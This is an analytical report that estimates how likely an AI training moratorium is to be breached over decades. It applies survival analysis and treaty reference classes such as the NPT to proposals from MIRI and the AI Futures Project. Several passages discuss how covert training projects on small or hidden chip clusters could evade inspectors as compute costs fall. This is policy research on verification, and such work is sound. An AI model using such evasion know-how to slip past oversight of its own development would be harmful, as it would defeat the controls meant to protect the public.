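# Estimating the chance that an AI moratorium is breached as defection gets cheaper

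## What a breach probability measures

An AI moratorium is an agreed and enforced stop to training AI systems above a stated level of computing power or capability. Supporters fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. Some want the stop to last for decades, but no agreement is certain to hold that long. If a moratorium has a small chance of failing each year, what is its chance of lasting twenty years, or forty?

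A 1% yearly risk of a breach adds up to about a one-in-three chance over forty years if the risk stays constant. It might rise, because the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling quickly. As it falls, more groups are able to cheat and their projects get harder to spot.

Unless stated otherwise, a breach in this report means that either a prohibited project reaches its goal before someone stops it or the agreement openly collapses. An illegal training run that inspectors find and shut down in its second month counts as an attempt rather than a breach.

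### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, has drafted an agreement for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the proposed ceiling.

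The draft would also ban keeping chips together outside a monitored facility if their combined computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. It also gives governments 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into declared sites. The text describes these numbers as best guesses.

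Scher and colleagues want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if the US and China paused without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They would keep the halt in place until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

Plan A is shorter and looser. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sets it out in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 explicitly as a recommendation and not a prediction. Its central demand is a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the two governments reach the deal in 2029 (Mowshowitz, *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026). They then let companies train stronger models under a ceiling that rises in step for both countries.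 They stop this around 2035, when the models match top human experts, and use those models to work on safety. Around 2040, if the safety work has succeeded, humans hand some powers of government to AI systems and resume the move to superintelligence. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

The full pause in Plan A lasts about five years, and the deal around it has to hold for eleven. The pause is short partly because the deal might be breached. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. The AI Futures Project also describes a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces a passage in which the project says that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade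 or so". The project adds that anyone who thinks the deal would be stable, and who doubts that training stronger AIs early helps with safety, should prefer Plan S.

The breach probability is therefore a crux between the two camps. MIRI's approach looks much better if a halt has a 90% chance of lasting forty years than if it has a 15% chance. Other proposals fall in between. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours heavy limits on the supply of computing power, and thinks they would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases even if algorithms kept improving.

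### The position in December 2026

No agreement of either kind is in force. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview with two academics who want a pause of about ten years built into chips.

So far, the two governments have only talked. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting contains that understanding. The understanding would not limit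 training anyway. In the same report, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calls on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*), but such a framework could fall well short of a halt. Some companies also want to go slower. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he had also disclosed a delay in the company's own training. A company can reverse such a delay whenever it likes.

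Any breach probability is therefore conditional. It is the chance that a moratorium fails, given that governments have signed one and begun to enforce it. The chance that they ever do so is a separate probability, and multiplying the two gives the chance that a moratorium both takes effect and fails.

### Why defection can get cheaper

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is convenient to regulate because large amounts of it require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to find.

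The cost of a prohibited run is roughly the number of operations it needs multiplied by the price per operation. Better chips lower that price, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

The MIRI limits would let anyone keep at most sixteen H100s unmonitored. At the rated speed in the sister treaty, 990 trillion operations per second each, those chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. At half that speed, a common assumption for real training, they would need four, which is slow enough to make a covert run of that size on permitted hardware unattractive. But if algorithms improve threefold a year for two years, the same capability takes a ninth of the operations, and the same chips at half speed would need only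 a little over five months.

MIRI's worry is that the compute needed for dangerous AI, an amount nobody knows, shrinks at the same rate. It does not fear a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would each year have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should do that.

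This is why their draft restricts AI research as well as chips. If the restriction works, algorithms should improve more slowly under a moratorium than they have in the open, but no one has tried it, so we can only guess how much more slowly. People also dispute how much the trend helps a small group. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement attributes about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that need large amounts of compute, which a hidden project would lack.

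### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, can turn a yearly risk into a long-run one. For example, a constant 1% risk each year leaves a 37% chance of getting through a century. Actuaries used early forms of survival analysis to price life insurance. Medical researchers now use it for patients and engineers for machine parts, and analysts of nuclear deterrence have used it to estimate the chance of war over a lifetime. An AI moratorium is more like the nuclear case than the insurance one because there is so little data. Actuaries can count thousands of deaths, but nobody has seen an AI moratorium fail, so the yearly risk has to be estimated from analogy and judgement.

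The hazard rate λ(t) is the rate per year at which breach occurs at time t, given that none has occurred before. Over a short time Δt, the chance of breach is about λ(t) × Δt. A hazard of 2% per year in year thirty therefore applies only to a moratorium that has lasted until then.

The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period:

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

With a constant rate, H = λ × T, so 2% a year for forty years gives H = 0.8. H can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. For example, 5% a year for forty years gives H = 2.

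The survival probability S is the chance of no breach up to year T. To get it, cut the period into many short steps. The moratorium gets through each step with probability 1 − λΔt, and to reach the end it has to get through all of them, so the probabilities multiply. As the steps shrink, the product approaches

S(T) = e^(−H(T))

where e is about 2.718. For H = 0.8 this comes to 0.45: a 45% chance of lasting and a 55% chance of breach. Simply multiplying 2% by forty would have suggested 80%. The difference arises because a moratorium can only be breached once, and the simple product keeps charging for risk after the agreement has already gone.

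People usually state risks as probabilities over a period ("a 5% chance this year"), and the formula wants a rate. If p is the chance of breach within one year, the constant rate that produces it is

λ = −ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small numbers the conversion hardly matters: 1% becomes 1.005% and 5% becomes 5.13%. For large ones it does, and an annual probability of 50% corresponds to a rate of 69%. A forecast that covers several years works the same way, with one more step of dividing by the number of years.

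The rates in the following table are illustrative inputs. None is anyone's estimate for a real agreement.

| Constant hazard rate | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving 40 years | Years until survival falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% a year | 90% | 82% | 139 |
| 1% a year | 82% | 67% | 69 |
| 2% a year | 67% | 45% | 35 |
| 5% a year | 37% | 14% | 14 |

Doubling the hazard lowers the moratorium's chance of lasting exactly as much as doubling the time does, so the table shows 67% for both 1% a year over forty years and 2% a year over twenty. For a 90% chance of lasting forty years, the hazard would have to stay at about 0.26% a year, or one chance in 380.

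For comparison, at least one pair of guesses about a specific deal has been published. A commenter who writes as one of Plan A's authors, replying to a sceptic under Mowshowitz's post, gives about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches AI beyond top human experts undetected before 2040, and "more like 50%" that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded by then. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, these convert to constant rates of just under 1% and about 6.3% a year.

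The second figure is worse than the bottom row of the table. If that risk stayed constant, which the commenter does not claim, a deal would have a 28% chance of lasting twenty years and an 8% chance of lasting forty. The figure probably overstates the risk of breach, since a deal can degrade badly without collapsing. Still, the two figures show that the commenter, who has modelled the problem, thinks politics is several times more likely than a secret laboratory to end the deal, at least in the first decade.

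### The trouble with a constant rate

A constant hazard assumes that a moratorium's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. A moratorium in its thirtieth year is just as likely to fail in the next twelve months as one signed last week. This assumption makes the calculation easier, but it is hard to believe for AI.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a project running on the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. On those figures, the hazard from hidden chips is close to zero for years and then climbs. Cheaper training also raises the hazard over time. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a dangerous system can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns, a deal between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible, because either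 could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

Some risks could fall over time. The equipment for monitoring data centres does not exist yet, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it would take one or two years to get ready, so a moratorium might be unusually weak in its first months. An agreement that has outlasted several changes of government may also be more likely to hold than a new one. These effects could offset the rise in risk for a while, but probably not if the cost of cheating keeps falling for decades.

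The error can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1% a year for the first twenty years and 3% a year for the next twenty. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the chance of lasting forty years is 45%, compared with 67% if the hazard had stayed at 1%. An observer in year twenty could not tell the two cases apart from the record of breaches, because the risk had been the same in both until then.

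## Choosing what counts as a breach and how long the halt must last

A hazard rate is always the rate of some particular event, and "the moratorium failed" could describe at least four:

- a rule violation, meaning any departure from the terms, down to a company that declares its chips late;
- a covert crossing, in which a hidden project passes the permitted level of compute or capability and inspectors don't notice;
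- a completed system, meaning finished AI of the kind the halt exists to prevent, such as a superintelligence;
- an open collapse, in which a government the agreement can't do without walks out, or the members stop enforcing it.

A breach, as defined earlier, means a completed system or an open collapse. The other two events matter because they happen more often and people can easily mistake them for failure.

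Some rule violation is close to certain if a moratorium lasts several decades and includes most of the world's governments. Agreements often survive violations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted the emissions plans due that February, and the agreement is still in force.

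A covert crossing is more serious, but it can still fall far short of disaster. A secret laboratory that copied DeepSeek-R1 would cross MIRI's proposed ceiling but produce a model that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low, which leaves a safety margin of unknown size between it and superintelligence. To reach superintelligence, a covert project would have to cross that whole margin before someone found and stopped it.

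Suppose, purely for illustration, that members violate some rule once every two years on average, that one violation in twenty is a covert crossing, and that one covert crossing in ten ends in a completed system. Add an illustrative 1.75% a year for open collapse. Taking each event on its own, as if nothing else could end the agreement first, the chances over thirty years are:

| Event | Illustrative rate | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
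| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule violation | 50% a year | over 99.9% |
| Covert crossing | 2.5% a year | 53% |
| Completed system | 0.25% a year | 7% |
| Open collapse | 1.75% a year | 41% |

So two people can both be right when one says that states will certainly break the moratorium and the other says that it will probably prevent superintelligence.

The events don't nest perfectly. A much better algorithm might let someone build a dangerous system below the compute ceiling while breaking only the ban on research. An open collapse may involve no violation, since a state can leave lawfully. Finke would let signatories withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about four months, so the other members would have some time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The halt would continue if Iceland withdrew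 but probably not if the United States did, so anyone forecasting "withdrawal" has to specify which state they mean.

### Adding the causes together

Statisticians use the term competing risks when any of several causes can end something and only the first counts. For example, a patient with heart disease may die of cancer first. In a moratorium, the competing risks are that someone completes a prohibited system and that the agreement openly collapses.

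Over a very short time, the chance that both happen is negligible, so the chance that either happens is the sum of the two. The hazards therefore add:

λ = λ(completed system) + λ(open collapse)

With the illustrative rates above, this gives 0.25% + 1.75% = 2% a year. The cumulative hazard over thirty years is 0.6, and the chance of lasting is 55%. When the rates are constant, each cause's share of the failures is its rate divided by the total, so open collapse accounts for 87.5% of them. That splits the 45% chance of failure into about 39.5 points for collapse and 5.6 for a completed system. Both are slightly lower than in the table because the other event sometimes comes first. If the rates change over time, the shares do too, and the chance of failure from one cause is its own hazard multiplied by survival and added up over the period:

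P(cause i by year T) = ∫₀ᵀ λᵢ(t) S(t) dt

The same calculation works for the Plan A commenter's guesses quoted earlier, 10% for a covert project and 50% for political failure by 2040. If the commenter estimated each danger separately, the combined rate is about 7.3% a year, the chance of avoiding both is 45%, and politics causes about 87% of the failures.

Using these sums to predict what would happen if one cause went away is riskier. With the illustrative rates, eliminating covert projects would raise thirty-year survival from 55% to 59%, but only if the hazard of collapse stayed the same. Inspections strict enough to catch every project could raise that hazard by driving a government out, or lower it by reassuring governments that nobody else is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of nullifying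 the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If so, fear of covert projects is itself a cause of collapse, and better detection would raise survival by more than the 59% estimate implies.

The two hazards also need different evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post lists, as separate research suggestions, a more serious look at how often past deals have declined and better models of covert projects, on which the project's team had differing intuitions.

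### What the halt is waiting for

A survival probability also needs an end date. Finke distinguishes between leaving an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and leaving because a member wants to go anyway. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey lists criteria for ending the treaty altogether, and most deal mainly with members who want to leave early. An AI moratorium would need such criteria, because most of its supporters want AI development to resume eventually.

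Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. The AI Futures Project notes that different versions of Plan S, its indefinite halt, have different conditions for restarting, such as progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence and human "uploads". The last two would give humanity better minds to work on the problem before it builds AI smarter than itself.

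These conditions are hard to write into a treaty. Finke grades several types, rating progress in safety research and social preparedness high for how accurately it tracks the real danger but only medium for how easily the parties could verify it. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it tracks the danger poorly. Companies with money at stake would try to meet the letter of any condition, and opponents of AI might try to keep it from ever being met. The exit rate should exclude exits that the parties declare too early, because those are not successes.

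Finke recommends deferring the choice. The parties would get five years to set up an organisation that proposes the conditions, and to agree on them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or terminate it. Termination at that point would free developers before anyone had shown that the danger had passed, so it should be grouped with open collapse even though nobody would have broken a rule. It also concentrates risk on a single date. If, for illustration, the chance of termination at year five were 20%, survival would be multiplied by 0.8, which adds 0.22 to the cumulative hazard, as much as eleven years at 2% a year.

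Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades because alignment is probably difficult and it will be hard to be confident in any solution. Some of their conditions necessarily take years to meet, such as a research field having a years-long track record. They also expect governments to want at least several years to deal with other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough, and leaders can shorten a long halt if things go well.

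The main objection to a halt lasting decades is that AI systems could do the alignment research much faster. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that systems able to solve it may be too dangerous to build. Their argument is a stronger case for preparing for such a long halt than for believing one is necessary. Their ban on AI research could help maintain the halt, but it could also slow the alignment work needed to end it.

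### When whole brain emulation could arrive

No one can reliably predict when alignment will be solved, and the AI Futures Project lists intelligence enhancement without a date. Whole brain emulation, the technology behind uploads, is somewhat easier to forecast because its progress is measurable. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

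Building a brain emulation takes recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring made from preserved tissue, and a model that fits both. The cost of reconstructing each neuron for the map has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording is less advanced, and no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

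Published dates for the first human brain emulation vary widely. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) gives an "optimistic" estimate of the late 2040s, but adds error bars of 20 to 50 years, which extend the range to the 2090s. The estimate depends on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests could happen within the decade.

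Neuroscientists as a group expect a longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. Only 7% to 12% of the people contacted replied, depending on the group. The 50% date is also coarse, because the available answers jumped from 2095 to 2125.

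A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if nobody builds human-level AI first, as would be the case under a working moratorium. But the post relies heavily on Schons and the 2025 report, so it adds little independent evidence.

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different things. Schons expects the first emulations to be assembled from many people's data rather than copied from one person. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a digital brain whose behaviour was indistinguishable from that of the brain it was based on. Their survey also came before PATHFINDER, a Google tool released in 2025 that, according to Schons, cuts the human work of checking neuron maps about eightyfold.

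A halt that waits for emulated scientists to solve alignment needs emulations that can learn, which are harder to build. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most feasibility studies assume frozen connections between neurons, and a brain with frozen connections can think for seconds or minutes but can't learn. The later dates forecast for emulation are probably closer to when emulations that can learn will arrive.

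The halt itself would change these dates, though it isn't clear in which direction. It could deprive brain researchers of help from advanced AI, but Schons doubts that this help would speed up their work much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue. Spending on the scale of today's AI industry could bring emulation forward, according to the forum post, and a moratorium might free up some of that money. By the post's estimate, each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, at least 600 times what MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored facility. According to the post, it is also doubtful that emulations would be clearly more trustworthy than AI. If the post is right, emulation could arrive without allowing the moratorium to end safely.

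The chance that a halt lasts long enough depends heavily on the choice of forecast. If a halt starts in 2030 with a constant hazard of 2% a year, both illustrative figures, it has a 70% chance of lasting until 2048, Schons's optimistic date. The chance falls to 41% for 2075 and 15% for 2125.

### A race between exit and breach

Picking one end date hides the uncertainty about how long the halt must last, so it is better to treat the exit as an event with its own rate. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) was an early step in this direction for emulation. Such a model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and collects the results.

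The simplest version needs no simulation. Let the exit condition arrive at a constant rate μ and breach at a constant rate λ. In any short time Δt, the chance of exit is about μΔt and the chance of breach about λΔt. Given that one of them happens, the chance that it is the exit is μ/(μ + λ). This is the same in every step, so it is also the answer for the whole race:

P(exit before breach) = μ / (μ + λ)

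Suppose, for illustration, that the mean wait for the exit is 30 years, so μ is 1/30, or 3.33% a year. If the breach hazard is 2% a year, the probability that the exit comes before a breach is 3.33/5.33 = 62.5%. If the exit always came after exactly 30 years, the probability would be e^(−0.6), or 55%.

In this case, uncertainty about how long the halt must last raises the chance that it lasts long enough, because a shorter wait raises that chance by more than an equally longer wait lowers it. If the wait is equally likely to be 10 or 50 years, the chances of lasting are 82% and 37%. Their average is 59%, again above the 55% for a wait of exactly 30 years.

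But a constant exit rate overstates emulation's chances. It implies a 3.3% chance of success in the first year, when researchers haven't yet emulated a fly. If emulation can't arrive for the first 15 years and the mean wait is still 30 years, the chance of a safe exit falls from 62.5% to 57%.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the exit rate raises the chance of a safe exit as much as halving the hazard does. With a 2% hazard, cutting the mean wait from 60 years to 30 raises that chance from 45% to 62.5%. In a field of fewer than 500 people, doubling the exit rate may be easier than halving the hazard.

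The result also depends on whether the treaty requires one condition or several for ending the halt. Suppose there are two independent conditions, each with a mean wait of 60 years. If either is enough, their rates add, the mean wait is 30 years, and the exit comes before a breach 62.5% of the time. If the treaty requires both, the mean wait is 90 years and the exit comes first 28% of the time. A cautious list of requirements like MIRI's protects against restarting too early, but each added requirement makes it more likely that a breach comes first.

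All of this assumes a constant hazard. A hazard that starts at zero, rises steadily to 4% in year thirty and keeps rising carries the same total risk over the first thirty years as the constant 2%. Both hazards are illustrative.

| Year of exit | Chance of lasting, constant 2% | Chance of lasting, rising hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 94% |
| 30 | 55% | 55% |
| 50 | 37% | 19% |

Under the rising hazard, doubling the wait quadruples the cumulative hazard because the added years are the most dangerous. If the exit date is uncertain and the mean wait is 30 years, the rising hazard's lower risk early on roughly offsets its higher risk later, and the chance that the halt holds until exit is about 63% under either hazard. With a mean wait of 60 years, the higher later risk outweighs the lower early risk, and the chance is 45% under the constant hazard and 41% under the rising one.

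## Estimating the starting hazard from past agreements

There is no past AI moratorium to learn from, so the usual way to estimate the first-year hazard is to use a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one that their failure rate is a reasonable first guess. The obvious candidates are treaties in which states gave up a dangerous or profitable technology.

The forecaster chooses a class of agreements, ideally before looking at how they fared, and counts the events of the kind being forecast. Dividing that count by the total number of years the agreements were in force (agreement-years) gives a crude annual rate. If three treaties each ran for twenty years and one of them then collapsed, the crude rate is one event in sixty agreement-years, or 1.7% a year.

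The crude rate is useless when no breaches have been observed, which is common for treaties. Fifty years without a breach gives an estimated hazard of zero, even though the treaty could still be breached. The crude rate also doesn't show how far off it might be.

### Turning a count into a rate

The Gamma-Poisson update, a standard Bayesian method, deals with both problems. It starts with a prior, which is a spread of beliefs about the hazard, and narrows it using the count.

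If the true hazard λ is constant, the chance of seeing exactly k events in T years follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = (λT)^k e^(−λT) / k!

With no events this reduces to e^(−λT), the survival formula from earlier. For the prior, statisticians often use a gamma distribution, which gives each possible value of λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b, so it works roughly like having already seen a events in b years. Multiplying the two expressions together gives a weight proportional to

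λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The whole update therefore takes two additions, and the new mean hazard is

(a + k) / (b + T)

Someone with no strong view beforehand can use the Jeffreys prior, which sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. After 50 years, the mean hazard is 0.5/50, or 1% a year, if there has been no event, and 1.5/50, or 3% a year, if there has been one. The ranges around these means are wide. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from almost zero to 3.8% a year with no event, and from 0.35% to 7.8% with one.

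The rule of three is a quicker check for a clean record. It gives the highest hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no event. For fifty clean years, solving e^(−50λ) = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/50, so the upper 95% bound is about 6% a year. This is higher than the 3.8% above because the Jeffreys prior puts a lot of weight on very low hazards. A flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives a mean of 2% and the same 6% bound.

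For a fifty-year record with no events, two reasonable priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, while counting one event triples the estimate. Deciding what counts as an event therefore matters more than choosing the prior.

### One treaty, several hazards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and bars every other member from acquiring any. The other members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only five states are now outside it: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which never joined, and North Korea, which left in 2003.

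The NPT has run for 56 full years. The table applies the Jeffreys prior to four events that someone might call a failure.

| Event since 1970 | Count | Mean rate | Middle 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty collapses | 0 | 0.9% a year | under 0.01% to 3.4% |
| A member withdraws | 1 | 2.7% a year | 0.3% to 7% |
| A state, member or not, gets its first bomb | 4 | 8% a year | 3% to 15% |
| A member secretly pursues a bomb | at least 6 | at least 11.6% a year | 5% to 20% |

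The four new nuclear states are India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. All four belong in a forecast for AI if the proposed halt is meant to be global, as MIRI's is, because a state that never signed would then count as much as one that cheated. But India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the NPT when they built their bombs, so if an AI halt bound every state from the start, North Korea would be the only close parallel and the rate would fall to 2.7%.

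*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because North Korea did part of the work as a member, left, and tested a bomb three years later. A state that did the same with superintelligence would have breached the moratorium under the definition used here, even if it had legally withdrawn before it finished.

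The choice of unit can also mislead, because a rate per member makes withdrawal look very rare. One withdrawal in very roughly 8,000 member-years is a rate of about 0.02% per member per year. Multiplying that by about 190 members brings the yearly chance that somebody leaves back to between 3% and 4%. The multiplication also treats all members as equally likely to leave, when most of them have never had the means or the wish to build a bomb.

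### Cheating that took years to find

The next table gives dates for the four best-known NPT violators and for two other treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Its members agreed to end CFC-11 production worldwide by 2010.

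| Case | Cheating began | Discovery | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years |
| Libya, nuclear | early 1980s | 2003 | about 20 years |
| Iran, nuclear | mid-1980s | 2002 | about 17 years |
| North Korea, nuclear | 1985 at the earliest, when it joined | 1992 | up to 7 years |
| Soviet Union, biological | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1989 | 14 years |
| CFC-11, mostly from eastern China | about 2013 | 2018 | about 5 years |

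Most of these dates are uncertain. The United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory, but Western governments learned the scale of the bioweapons programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Discovery often depended on luck. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) notes that neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's large bomb project until they stumbled on it at the end of the Gulf War.

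None of the six cases ended the treaty that was broken, but half of the cheats reached their goal. The Soviet Union got germ weapons, North Korea got a bomb, and the CFC-11 makers sold their product. As far as anyone knows, Iraq, Libya and Iran never reached their goals.

The delays also affect the arithmetic. They average about twelve years, so a treaty with no known cheating since 2014 has not really had twelve clean years. Suppose discovery takes d years on average and is equally likely at any moment while the cheating lasts. A record of T years then carries only as much information as

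T − d(1 − e^(−T/d))

years of perfect observation. For T = 50 and d = 12 this comes to 38 years. The mean hazard after fifty apparently clean years rises from 1% to 1.3%, and the rule-of-three bound goes from 6% to about 8%. Both are probably still too low, because an average taken over discovered cases leaves out any that nobody has found. Open collapse needs no such correction, since everyone notices it at once.

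### Famous treaties are mostly survivors

The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol come to mind first because they are still in force. They have lasted a combined 144 years without a collapse, which gives a mean hazard of 0.35% a year under the Jeffreys prior. A moratorium with that hazard would have an 87% chance of lasting forty years.

The sample can also include two agreements that ended. New START limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals from 2011. It was the last treaty to do so and expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The United States left the second agreement, the Iran nuclear deal, within three years. Together they add two events but only 18 agreement-years, which raises the mean hazard to 2.5/162, or 1.5% a year, more than four times the figure for the surviving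 agreements alone.

A critic of Plan A could go further and argue that a US-China deal would resemble New START and the Iran deal more than a treaty with 190 members. Those two alone give a mean of 2.5/18, or 14% a year. But choosing agreements known to have failed repeats the original mistake in reverse. A sound estimate would count the outcomes of every arms-control and environmental agreement above a stated size, including the obscure ones.

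A yearly rate also describes New START poorly, because the treaty's chance of ending was low in most years and very high on one known date. The United States accused Russia of violating it, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but neither side withdrew, and the treaty ended when its term ran out. If the text of an AI agreement is available, an estimate should model its expiry and renewal dates separately and leave expirations out of the count that sets the background rate.

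### What the proliferation studies add

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, Meyer (1984) built the first statistical model of which states seek nuclear weapons. He found that political and military motives explained past decisions better than technical capacity did. If the same is true of AI, cheaper training will raise the hazard by less than a count of capable actors would suggest, because many of them won't want to cheat.

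Later researchers turned to hazard models, which estimate how a state's circumstances raise or lower its rate of going nuclear. A common form is

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(βx)

where λ₀ is a baseline hazard, x is some feature of the state, such as having a hostile neighbour, and β is the coefficient that the researcher estimates. A coefficient of 0.7 means that one extra unit of x roughly doubles the hazard, and −0.7 means that it roughly halves it.

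Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, fitted models of this kind to data that separate exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons into three stages. They also used multinomial logit, which estimates the chance that a state is in each of several categories. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development and external threats. Lacking a security guarantee from a great power and having weak ties to the world economy were also risk factors. Jo and Gartzke (2007) also studied what creates demand for nuclear weapons, such as long-running rivalries and military disputes.

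The staged design is worth copying for AI because a state that is exploring can still be persuaded to stop. An estimate that counts exploration together with acquisition will greatly overstate the hazard of a breach.

The literature is less useful for setting the level of the hazard. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under different dates. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, retested 31 variables that earlier studies had called significant. Few explained the historical pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. Modellers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, tried to predict states' behaviour in past years from the data for each year. They had to treat Singh and Way's classification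 as the truth, and they acknowledge that their final models are not perfectly calibrated.

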